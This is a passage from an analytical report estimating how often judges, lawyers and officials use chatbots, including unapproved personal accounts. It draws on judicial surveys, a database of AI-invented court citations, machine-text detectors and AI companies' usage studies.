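The sampling error on the 29 percent is about eight points either way. Non-response could matter much more, since 390 of the judges in the sample did not answer. The share in the full sample would be 6 percent if none of them used ChatGPT and 84 percent if all of them did. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the direction of the error is uncertain because, as Jaitley and colleagues note, judges who use AI may have been more willing to reply than others, or less.

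The survey also asked judges how they used AI in their work. Of the 110 who answered, 33 used it for legal research, 2 to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 3 to edit them. Five used it to inform decisions and 2 to make them. About half chose "I don't use AI in my work", but 15 of these judges had earlier reported using one of the listed tools, including 3 who used one weekly.

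The survey asked about tools and tasks separately, so its results don't show which tool a judge used for research. All 33 judges who did legal research with AI could have used Westlaw's AI features, which had 43 users, but up to 32 of them could have used ChatGPT. The judges' comments suggest that they used Westlaw more for this. One had used ChatGPT to outline a training programme but never for casework, and several allowed AI research only inside Westlaw or its competitor Lexis.

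The judges also answered for their staff, and 40 percent reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss such use than to report use that didn't happen. Before the lawyer's letter arrived, Neals could honestly have answered that nobody in chambers used AI. The answers are probably least reliable for the 20 percent of chambers that formally prohibit AI, where staff have most reason to hide it. One judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did. Neither the court's web logs nor a search of the judge's own accounts would show that use.

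### Brazil, Colombia and the UNESCO survey

In May 2024 the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, emailed a questionnaire to every judge and court employee in the country. Responses came from 1,681 judges (9 percent) and 16,844 staff (6 percent). CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* reports that about half of each group had used generative AI for text, either privately or at work. About a third of these users, or a sixth of all respondents, had used it for their work.

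CNJ also asked which version people mainly used, a question that Jaitley and colleagues left out:

| Version mainly used, among Brazilian users | Judges | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 76% | 90% |
| Paid for by the user | 23% | 8% |
| Provided by the court | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Only 5 of the 831 judges who used generative AI relied mainly on a court's own version. The question covered private as well as professional use, so a judge with free ChatGPT at home and a court tool at work might have chosen "free". But because so few people reported a court version, most professional use in mid-2024 was probably on accounts that judges and staff had obtained themselves.

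CNJ argues that its sample has no selection bias because the respondents' ages and genders resemble those of the whole judiciary. People interested in AI may still have been more likely to open an email about it, which that comparison cannot rule out. The list of tasks separates legal research from work on case documents, but it has no option for deciding a case. It also counts professional and private use together. About 15 percent of the judges who used generative AI had used it to search for case law, but some may have been preparing a lecture, since many judges teach.

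In July 2024, 3,152 people, more than 8 percent of Colombia's judicial personnel, answered a survey by the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which governs the courts. Of these, 29 percent had used an AI tool to make their job easier or faster. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) combines this result with two surveys of people taking a 50-hour course on AI. In the course surveys, the share using AI for work rose from 34 percent at the start to 56 percent at the end. Part of the increase may come from who replied, because 1,391 people answered the first survey and only 824 the second.

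More than 80 percent of the AI users on the course had free versions. Their most common use of chatbots at work was searching for case law (59 percent). Only 4 percent before the course and 1 percent after it said they had used a chatbot's answer without checking or correcting it. Others may have been reluctant to admit this in a survey attached to a course on responsible use.

UNESCO surveyed its network of legal professionals in late 2023. In draft guidelines for courts, UNESCO (2024) reported that 44 percent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, and that 9 percent had received guidelines or training from their organisations. The 563 respondents came from 96 countries and included prosecutors, lawyers and researchers as well as judges and court staff, so the figures do not describe judges alone. Gutiérrez and Peralta report that half of these users had used AI only once or used it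 about once a month.

| Survey | Are personal accounts separate from court tools? | Are research, drafting and deciding separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Jaitley and colleagues, US judges | No, only the names of the tools | Yes, but not matched to tools |
| CNJ, Brazilian judges and staff | Yes, by the version mainly used | Research and drafting only |
| Gutiérrez and Peralta, Colombian course participants | Yes | Research and drafting, but deciding is not among the main reported uses |
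| UNESCO, legal professionals | Not in the 44 percent | Not in the 44 percent |

### From judges' use to judgments

These surveys leave little doubt that many judges use AI, but they don't show that a similar share of judgments passes through unsanctioned chatbots. There are reasonable arguments on both sides of that question.

Those who think many judgments pass through unsanctioned chatbots can point out that a chatbot may affect a judgment without drafting any of it. An intern in New Jersey used ChatGPT for research, and false quotations ended up in the court's opinion. Research for a ruling is consequential, so the tiny number of US judges who draft orders with AI does not account for all the use that matters. Law clerks and interns do much of the research, and judges know only some of what they do. In Brazil and Colombia, where researchers asked about accounts, the great majority of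 users had free ones.

Much of the AI that US judges use is part of legal databases that courts already pay for. Judges who use ChatGPT may be preparing speeches or testing the technology. One judge's clerk wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. The tool cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. A judge could truthfully report this as AI use in chambers, even though the tool's memo did not affect any ruling.

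The share of judges who use chatbots is also very different from the share of judgments involving them. In an invented example, 30 percent of judges consult a chatbot once a month, half of those consultations concern a case, and each judge issues 20 orders a month. Chatbots are then used on fewer than 1 percent of orders (0.3 × 0.5 / 20). But if each judge also has three staff who each consult a chatbot about a different case every week, the share is about two-thirds. The share of orders depends mostly on staff, and the US survey covers them only through the judges' own reports.

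The evidence shows that some judgments have passed through unsanctioned chatbots, and that this happened in Brazil and Colombia well before their courts offered many alternatives. It is not enough to estimate the proportion of such judgments in any of these countries.

### ChatGPT's answers in a Colombian judgment

A Colombian judge openly used ChatGPT in an appeal about an autistic boy whose mother wanted his health insurer to waive fees and pay for his transport to therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about the right to health of autistic children and included the questions and answers in the reasons for the judgment.

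Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). According to Lexir's *IA en procesos judiciales de tutela* (2024), it examined whether the judge had violated the parties' right to due process, because of doubts about whether the decision had come from the judge or the AI. The court found no violation because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. It held that judges may use such tools for support but not to replace their own reasoning, and that they must disclose the use and check the results.

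This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. A finished judgment does not show when its author used the chatbot, and a judge who consulted it first could still present the human reasoning first. A dated chat history, compared with earlier drafts, would be much better evidence.

The Constitutional Court also had the ruling sent to every court in the country, as a guide from the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) explains. Many judges and staff therefore learned that they could use generative AI under certain conditions, though this did not mean that any particular account was approved.

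### Who can approve a judge's tools

In a city government, the IT department or the mayor can approve a chatbot. Judges decide cases independently and usually set the rules for their own staff, so it is less obvious who could approve one for judges and their staff.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it had issued interim guidance for the US federal courts on 31 July, eleven days after Wingate's order. The guidance consists of suggestions, including not delegating decisions to AI and checking all AI output. It also encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use "locally approved AI tools", so approval is largely a local matter.

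In comments to Jaitley and colleagues, judges differed in their understanding of which AI tools they could use. One described the approved tools in the judiciary as "basically nil" but used what was available through Westlaw. Another was still waiting for the district to receive approved tools. A third judge wanted to use the AI features in Lexis or Westlaw but believed that this was "not yet allowed". About one in three of the judges permitted AI in their chambers, and a quarter had no official policy.

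Whether a judge's own ChatGPT account counts as unsanctioned depends on which institution has to approve it. If the judge's chambers decide, a judge can approve any tool by choosing to use it, and only staff can break the rules. If the court or the judiciary as a whole decides, the account is unsanctioned unless that body has approved it, even if a careful chambers policy allows it.

The second reading is better for counting unsanctioned use. It matches the treatment of Kingsland's city manager, who could not approve a personal account merely by using it. A judge's permission also does not change the provider's terms or how long the provider keeps the text. But this reading limits judicial independence, because whoever approves the tools gains some influence over how judges research the law. Rules on accounts and confidential data would interfere less than rules on what a judge may ask.

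Colombia and Brazil have set national rules. In December 2024, Colombia's Superior Council told judicial personnel not to use the free versions of general or commercial chatbots. Most of the AI users in the course surveys from earlier that year would have had to change tools to comply.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) was more permissive. In a decision on a request to forbid judges from using ChatGPT to write rulings, it did not impose a ban but emphasised that people must supervise every stage of a case. The CNJ had itself asked ChatGPT to write an announcement for its own survey and based part of the invitation email on the result.

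CNJ (2025) later adopted a resolution that gives preference to tools that courts provide and monitor. Itabira Online reported that if a court offers none, judges may contract for a chatbot themselves, subject to CNJ's risk criteria. The same subscription could therefore be permitted for one judge but not for another whose court already has its own tool. By the end of 2025, CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) listed 157 AI projects in 43 courts. Not all of them are chatbots, but the 2024 figure, which showed a tiny share of people using court versions, is probably out of date.

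The response to the two faulty orders has divided opinion in the United States. Grassley, in *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, argued that judges remain responsible for what their staff do and asked for formal rules. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors objected to Neals's ban and favoured learning to use the technology. A ban like Neals's makes clear which staff use is unsanctioned, but also gives staff a reason to hide it. The Administrative Office gave Grassley no figures on AI use in chambers. It does not systematically track even the cases in which judges act on suspected AI use in lawyers' filings, which are much easier to see.

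## Invented citations and machine-written text as evidence of use

The false quotations in the two withdrawn US court orders show that a finished document can point to chatbot use even when nobody outside the office has seen the chats. Researchers look for citations to cases or studies that do not exist, and for wording that chatbots use more often than people do.

### Charlotin's database of court decisions

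In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found, or at least implied, that a party relied on invented material, usually a fake citation. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

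By late November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) recorded the earlier totals as 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December. Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) counted 11 cases in the United States in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July.

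Better searching could explain some of this growth. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better searching should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point, but fewer judges knew in 2023 that chatbots invent cases. Charlotin's database excludes rulings that call a citation wrong without mentioning AI, so better searching would not have added them.

Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 fell, however, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. At the same rate, the full fourth quarter would have about 200 cases, nearly half below the third. Such a sharp fall within weeks looks more like a delay in finding recent rulings than a change in lawyers' habits. The US total also rose by 252 between 27 July and 10 October, or 3.4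 a day, compared with 3.2 a day for the 2026 cases in Langham's count. Some of the 252 may be older rulings that Charlotin found late, so the decline could still be real, but its size is not yet clear.

Even a real decline in faulty filings would not mean that fewer lawyers use chatbots. If a new model invents citations half as often and twice as many lawyers use it, the number of faulty filings stays the same.

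### Who gets caught, and with which tool

In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, tallied the 1,492 US entries. People without lawyers accounted for 885 (59 percent) and lawyers for 587 (39 percent). The other 20 or so concerned experts, judges, prosecutors and others. By comparison, *The New Pro Se*, a study of 2.8 million filings, found that about 17 percent of federal civil plaintiffs now represent themselves. People without lawyers may use chatbots more, but they are also less able to check the results, because many US judgments are available only in paid databases.

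Few entries involve government lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and identifies two government offices among them, a public defender and the attorneys for a county. The database then contained no US prosecutors. By May 2026, Charlotin had added a Georgia case, listing both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The state's supreme court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order. The entry lists the tool as "unidentified".

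In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case in a High Court dispute. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) traces the citation to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor may have had no chatbot account, and a ban on unapproved chatbots might not have prevented the error.

The idea of unsanctioned use also fits most of the private lawyers in the database poorly. Of the 129 firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's sample, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers who practise alone have no employer to approve or forbid a tool, and neither do people who represent themselves. Their entries are evidence of chatbot use in court, but not of officials or employees evading an institution's rules.

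The tool is usually unknown. Among the 587 US lawyer entries, Vaquill found 321 that list it as "implied" and 145 as "unidentified". Only 117, or 20 percent, name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity, while 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn found a named tool in 30 percent of cases, and it was ChatGPT in just over half of those. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise reports that the people caught had most often used chatbots.

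A named chatbot may be a corporate version rather than a consumer one. Pfefferkorn's ChatGPT category includes firms' in-house versions and an app built on ChatGPT, and Copilot comes in free and corporate forms. Courts also tend to learn which tool was used from the person who used it. A lawyer who relied on an expensive legal product has a reason to name it, because doing so shifts some of the blame, but one who used free ChatGPT against the firm's policy has a reason to be vague. Consumer tools may therefore be more common in the cases where the tool is unnamed than in the 20 percent where it is named.

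### From one entry back to the uses behind it

For a filing to enter Charlotin's database, someone must use a chatbot to prepare it, the chatbot must invent a citation, and nobody must remove that citation before the filing goes to court. The opponent or the court must then notice, a judge must discuss the invented citation in a ruling, and Charlotin must find the ruling. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps after the first gives the share of chatbot-assisted filings that end up in the database. One divided by that share is the average number of chatbot-assisted filings per entry.

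All the percentages in this table are invented:

| | Few filings per entry | Middle case | Many filings per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invents a citation | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Nobody removes it | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| The opponent or the court notices | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| A ruling discusses it | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Charlotin finds the ruling | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| **Chatbot-assisted filings per entry** | about 21 | 400 | about 8,900 |
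| **Filings behind 587 entries** | about 12,000 | about 235,000 | about 5.2 million |

None of the percentages is absurd, yet the highest result is more than 400 times the lowest. Even small errors compound, and halving all five percentages in the middle case would multiply the number of filings by 32.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured something close to the first step. They gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, invented 6.57 percent of its citations. If a filing took ten citations from it and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was invented would be 49 percent (1 − 0.9343¹⁰). That is higher than any figure in the first row, but a lawyer who uses a chatbot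 only to tidy paragraphs runs almost no risk of this error.

The later steps seem to differ greatly between courts. In *Handling Hallucinations*, UNC Law Library put the US cases at about 720 in federal courts and 340 in state courts. Yet *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that state and municipal courts handle over 90 percent of the country's civil litigation. Federal filings may contain more citations, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Federal judges probably also write more of the rulings that Charlotin can find. The United States probably dominates the database for a similar reason, since Charlotin says its court information is more accessible than other countries'.

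The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK list that includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. It reached 100 cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That is a reasonable description of detected fabrications, since more than 600,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025, but it is weak evidence of how often people use chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of filings that an AI tool has apparently assembled but whose citations are all real. These filings would not enter the database just because an AI tool assembled them.

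The total is a rough minimum for filings with AI-invented material, apart from the few entries in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. It is not a minimum for unsanctioned use, because an entry would also have to show that the user worked for an institution, which tool they used and that the institution had not approved it. The Georgia prosecutor's entry shows only the first of these, and most entries show none.

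### Estimating how much text a machine wrote

The use of chatbots can also be estimated when documents contain no mistakes. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), by Liang, Zhang and colleagues, estimates the share of machine-written text in whole collections of documents without judging any single document. The collections include consumer complaints, company press releases, job advertisements and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams.

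The method relies on chatbots using some words more often than people do. Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of sentences written by people and 9 percent of sentences written by a chatbot. If it appears in 2 percent of the sentences in a new collection, the machine-written share is (2 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 12.5 percent. Liang and colleagues combine many words because a new topic or a change in house style could also make any one word more common.

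They take documents from before ChatGPT's release as the human sample and have a language model write comparable text as the machine sample. From these they calculate how probable each new sentence would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if a machine had, Q(x). A collection in which a share α of the sentences is machine-written should then follow a mixture of the two:

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

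The computer tries different values of α and keeps the one that makes the sentences in the collection most probable overall, by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)].

The estimated share of sentences written by a chatbot in the UN press releases rose from 3.1 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1 percent in the third, and to 13.7 percent by the third quarter of 2024. Teams in Latin America and the Caribbean reached about 20 percent, and those in other regions 11 to 14 percent. The 13.7 percent figure could mean that a chatbot wrote about one entire release in seven, or a few sentences in every release.

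Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and machine text whose proportions they knew. On UN releases, it estimated the machine-written share at 2.5 percent when the true share was zero, 13.1 percent when it was 10 and 15.6 percent when it was 12.5. These estimates were about three points too high. If the same error applies to the real releases, the true share was about 10.6 percent when the estimate was 13.7 percent, and less than 1 percent in early 2023, when the estimate was 3.1 percent.

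Even so, the researchers call their results a lower bound, because the method cannot reliably detect machine text that people have heavily edited or that closely resembles human writing. Both errors can occur at once, and which is larger depends on how much the press officers edited.

Detectors may also mistake the writing of UN staff who use English as a second language for machine-written text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 89 of 91 English essays by non-native speakers were wrongly flagged by at least one of seven commercial-style detectors. The UN estimate is less vulnerable to this error because its human sample consists of the organisation's own earlier releases. If its writers' English had always looked machine-written, the estimate would have been high before ChatGPT existed.

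Press releases rarely decide anyone's rights or benefits, so the UN result is weak evidence of chatbot use in consequential work. It does show that a formal institution's public writing changed within months of ChatGPT's release.

### Complaints, motions and government documents

Studies from 2026 cover documents closer to law and policy, mostly using software that judges each text separately. Shah and Levy sampled 200 federal civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1.0 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18.0 percent in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, sampling error alone means the last figure could be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent.

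Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Pangram is a proprietary black box and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite, Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), did not include legal text. That benchmark found almost no false alarms or missed cases. The objection is weak for false alarms, because the complaints from before 2023 are legal text and Pangram flagged only one. It is stronger for missed cases, because those old complaints contain no machine-written text and so cannot show how much of it Pangram overlooks in new ones.

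*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) recommends treating a detector's score as a noisy measurement rather than a label, and correcting for known error rates. Rearranging the formula from the Victorian file review does this, with h again the share of machine-written documents caught and e the share of the others wrongly flagged:

true share = (share flagged − e) / (h − e)

For the complaints, the false-alarm rate e is about 0.1 percent, so it hardly affects the estimate, unlike in Victoria. If Pangram detects 96 percent of the complaints that contain machine-written text, the true share in early 2026 is about 19 percent. If it detects only half, because people edited the drafts, the share is 36 percent.

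The sample comes from an archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents, so it contains too few complaints by people without lawyers. Shah and Levy therefore think their figure of 18 percent is probably too low for federal complaints as a whole. But the missing complaints are from private individuals, and the study does not separate lawyers from people representing themselves, so the figure is not an estimate for lawyers, let alone government lawyers.

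Politicians' writing shows the same trend. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) identifies at least one machine-written paragraph in over 15 percent of UK motions and over 9 percent of Swedish ones by 2026. Because one flagged paragraph is enough to count a motion, the chance of a false positive grows with the motion's length. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human paragraphs, it would flag almost 10 percent of ten-paragraph motions written entirely by people (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The two countries' figures are therefore comparable only if their motions are of similar length or the detector makes very few mistakes. The flagged paragraph may also come from an aide or a campaign group rather than the member whose name is on the motion.

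Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, applied Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, to 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources. Pangram flagged almost nothing from 2021. By early 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of machine writing. On average, Pangram flagged 5 percent of a document across the US sources (95 percent interval 1 to 11 percent) and 7 percent across the Chinese ones (2 to 12 percent).

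| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share of text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% (7–19%) |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% (2–21%) |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% (4–17%) |
| News from DARPA, a US military research agency | 13 | 8% (0–20%) |
| AI-related documents in the US *Federal Register* | 86 | no signal |
| White House science office | 5 | no signal |

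Finding no flagged documents is much stronger evidence for the *Federal Register*, where US agencies publish rules and notices, than for the White House office. If a detector flags none of 86 documents, a true rate of flaggable documents above about 3.4 percent is unlikely, whereas the rate could still be 45 percent if it flags none of five. Obvious machine writing therefore seems rare in the documents in this study with the most legal force in the United States. However, agencies edit such texts heavily, and a chatbot that summarised the public comments behind a rule would leave no trace in the rule's wording.

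Pangram partly funded the study, and Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is limited. They also warn against drawing confident conclusions about individual documents. No estimate with comparable checks appears to have been published yet for judgments. An invented case proves that something went wrong in the judgment citing it, but the share of judgments containing machine-written text remains unknown.

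### Official reports with invented references

Invented references have also appeared in reports that governments wrote or paid for. In May 2025 a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some links in the references contained a tag associated with OpenAI's software. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and the commission published a corrected version.

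The tag is better evidence than the missing studies alone, since a careless person can also garble a reference. It points to ChatGPT or another product built on OpenAI's models. It does not show who used the product, whether the department had approved it, or whether the product wrote any of the report's text as well as its references.

In another well-known case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for people on unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 and agreed to repay part of its fee, but maintained that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected.

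The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The department held the licence, and the system ran in its own part of that cloud. Invented references are therefore not always a sign that someone used a personal ChatGPT account.

At the time of the original report, GPT-4o was also available in ChatGPT. An official with a free account could have produced the same kind of false reference, and similar word choices, as a consultant using the department's system. Invented citations and word frequencies therefore cannot show whether someone used a consumer account or an approved tool. In the Australian case, the public learned which system Deloitte had used only because the firm disclosed it after Rudge found the errors.

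## What chatbot companies' own usage studies can show

A chatbot's provider can usually tell a personal account from a department's licence because it records each user's plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish regular studies of what people use their chatbots for. These studies draw on far more conversations than any public records request has produced, but neither company appears to have published an estimate of how much official work passes through personal accounts.

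### From private chats to published percentages

The best-known of these studies is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, including David Deming of Harvard. It covers adults' consumer accounts, not those that institutions buy. Harvard puts the sample at about 1.1 million, and ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* puts it at 1.5 million. The discrepancy hardly affects the results. With a million randomly chosen messages, the sampling error on any share is at most a tenth of a percentage point, and mistakes in sorting the messages matter more.

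OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular release. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, offer the latest edition for download, with data up to September 2026. In the documentation for the first version, OpenAI explains how it gets from private chats to public figures:

1. OpenAI draws 100,000 messages a month from consumer accounts whose holders have given their age as 18 or over.
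2. Software removes personal details from the text.
3. A language model reads each message, along with earlier ones from the same conversation, and labels it. One label records whether the message is probably part of someone's work, and the instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example.
4. OpenAI counts the labels and adds random noise to the counts.
5. It publishes the shares to three decimal places, after merging rare work activities into an "other" category.

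The noise gives what mathematicians call differential privacy, a limit on how much the published figures can reveal about any one message. For any possible set of results, the rule is:

P(results with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(results without it) + δ

OpenAI set ε at 2 and δ at one divided by the number of messages in the period. Including a particular message can therefore make any given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. Because of the sampling, a given official's chats are also unlikely to be in the data. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a monthly sample of 100,000 includes one message in 780,000. If the caseworker in the opening example sent thirty messages, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about one in 26,000. The statistics add almost nothing to the family's risk, which comes from the original file on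 OpenAI's servers.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Economic Index, for which it has Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) added a question about whether a conversation is for work, education or personal use. The March edition covered one week in February and, according to The Decoder, one million conversations. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) began sampling some conversations every day. About 35 percent of Claude conversations were personal on weekdays, and just under half at weekends.

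ChatGPT's consumer accounts have a different mix of work and other use. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. The number of work messages still more than tripled, because total use grew so fast. In the first quarter of 2026, the balance between work and other use followed past trends, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Differences in method explain some of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, since OpenAI labels messages and Anthropic labels whole conversations, which are closer to tasks.

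### How a conversation gets an occupation

Both companies use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the activities of each occupation. Anthropic uses a classifier to match each conversation to the task it most resembles, then assigns the conversation to the occupation that typically involves that task. Because the occupation is inferred from the text, a tenant who asks Claude to check a lease for a small business may be counted as doing legal work, although no lawyer took part. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify its users' jobs.

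The June edition gives no share for legal or administrative tasks, but it includes a check on the method. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of these respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. The survey is not representative, but the size of the gap suggests that managers mostly use Claude for tasks that O*NET lists under other jobs, so counting management tasks would miss most of the managers.

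Chin and Richmond found the same pattern in ChatGPT accounts whose owners had stated their occupation. Generic tasks that fit almost any job, such as writing emails, made up 61.5 percent of work messages. Among legal staff, 56 percent of the remaining messages concerned tasks from other occupations. In all seven other occupation groups, the three most common legal tasks included communicating with government agencies, which the researchers class as closest to legal work.

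Labeling messages "legal" can mislead, because most of them may come from people who are not lawyers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 of 100 users are lawyers who send 20 legal messages each, and the other 98 users send one each. The lawyers send 40 of the 138 legal messages, and the other users send the remaining 71 percent. If one lawyer in ten works for a public body, public lawyers send about 3 percent of the messages.

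OpenAI's list of 332 work activities includes some that sound official, such as "Make legal decisions" and "Draft legislation or regulations". The Kingsland city manager's request to rewrite another county's data centre rules would fit the second, but so would a similar request from a lobbyist, a campaigner or perhaps a politics student. The classifier's instructions require direct evidence that the user is personally trying to carry out the activity, but the conversation is the only evidence available.

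Broader labels are even less useful. *How People Use ChatGPT* groups the 332 activities into 41. One of these, making decisions and solving problems, ranked first or second in every occupation for which the researchers could report at least two activities. That label could cover both refusing someone's benefits and choosing a font. In a later review of the companies' studies, Deming concluded that the same seven work activities dominate AI use in nearly every occupation. If so, researchers cannot tell from a list of activities which users are public servants.

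### Government users in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has a better way to identify some officials, because many people sign up with a work email address. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* used the domains of professional email addresses to match US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans to industries. Public administration accounted for 5 percent of these weekly users in data through July 2025, about the same as health care.

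This is the closest any provider has come to counting officials with consumer accounts. But the 5 percent is a share of users with professional addresses, not a share of officials. OpenAI did not publish how many people that represents or what they used the accounts for. An official with a government address may have permission to use the account, or may use it only for personal tasks. People hiding their use from an employer would probably sign up with a private address, which the count excludes.

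The other figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), which announced a product for government agencies. It reports that more than 90,000 users at over 3,500 US federal, state and local agencies had sent more than 18 million messages since 2024, or about 200 per user over roughly a year. OpenAI does not explain how it identified these users or which plans they had. The agencies it names as examples used its Enterprise or Team products, which institutions buy. However, an average of 26 users per agency seems low if all 3,500 had institutional contracts, so the total may also include people who signed up individually with government email addresses.

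OpenAI's count of 90,000 users is almost certainly incomplete, and it probably missed most of the officials who used ChatGPT in 2024. OpenAI puts the US public-sector workforce at about 23 million, so 90,000 users would be 0.4 percent of it. Giesecke put AI use among state and local employees at 26 percent in 2024. The gap is too large for sample bias and the use of other products to explain.

### One message in 100,000

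Even a very small share of ChatGPT's traffic could amount to a lot of official work. Nobody has published that share, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose that at least one message in 100,000 comes from an official who is using an unapproved consumer account for consequential work. The newest published volume is the 2.6 billion messages a day that the Harvard Gazette (2025) reports for July 2025. Suppose also that a task takes 13 messages on average, which is the median number of exchanges in Claude chats that produce a blog post or an article. Then:

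- messages per month: 2.6 billion × 30 / 100,000 = 780,000
- tasks per month: 780,000 / 13 = 60,000

The result is a minimum only if the assumed share is right. If the true share were one in a million, the result would be 6,000 tasks a month worldwide. The volume is probably too low for late 2026, since ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) mentions more than a billion. People also tend to use ChatGPT more over time, sending 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

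These 60,000 tasks would barely appear in the Signals data. A monthly sample of 100,000 messages would include one such message on average, and none in about 37 percent of months. Even if OpenAI created a category for consequential official work, its published share would round to 0.000. A category must make up at least 0.05 percent of messages, or 1.3 million a day at the 2025 volume, to show up as more than zero.

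A larger sample would solve the rounding problem, but this category is so rare that false alarms could easily outnumber real cases, as in the Victorian file review.

### What the companies could measure

To count consequential work in unsanctioned accounts, a provider would need to know, for each message, whether the user works for a public body, whether that body has approved the account, and whether the work contributes to a decision.

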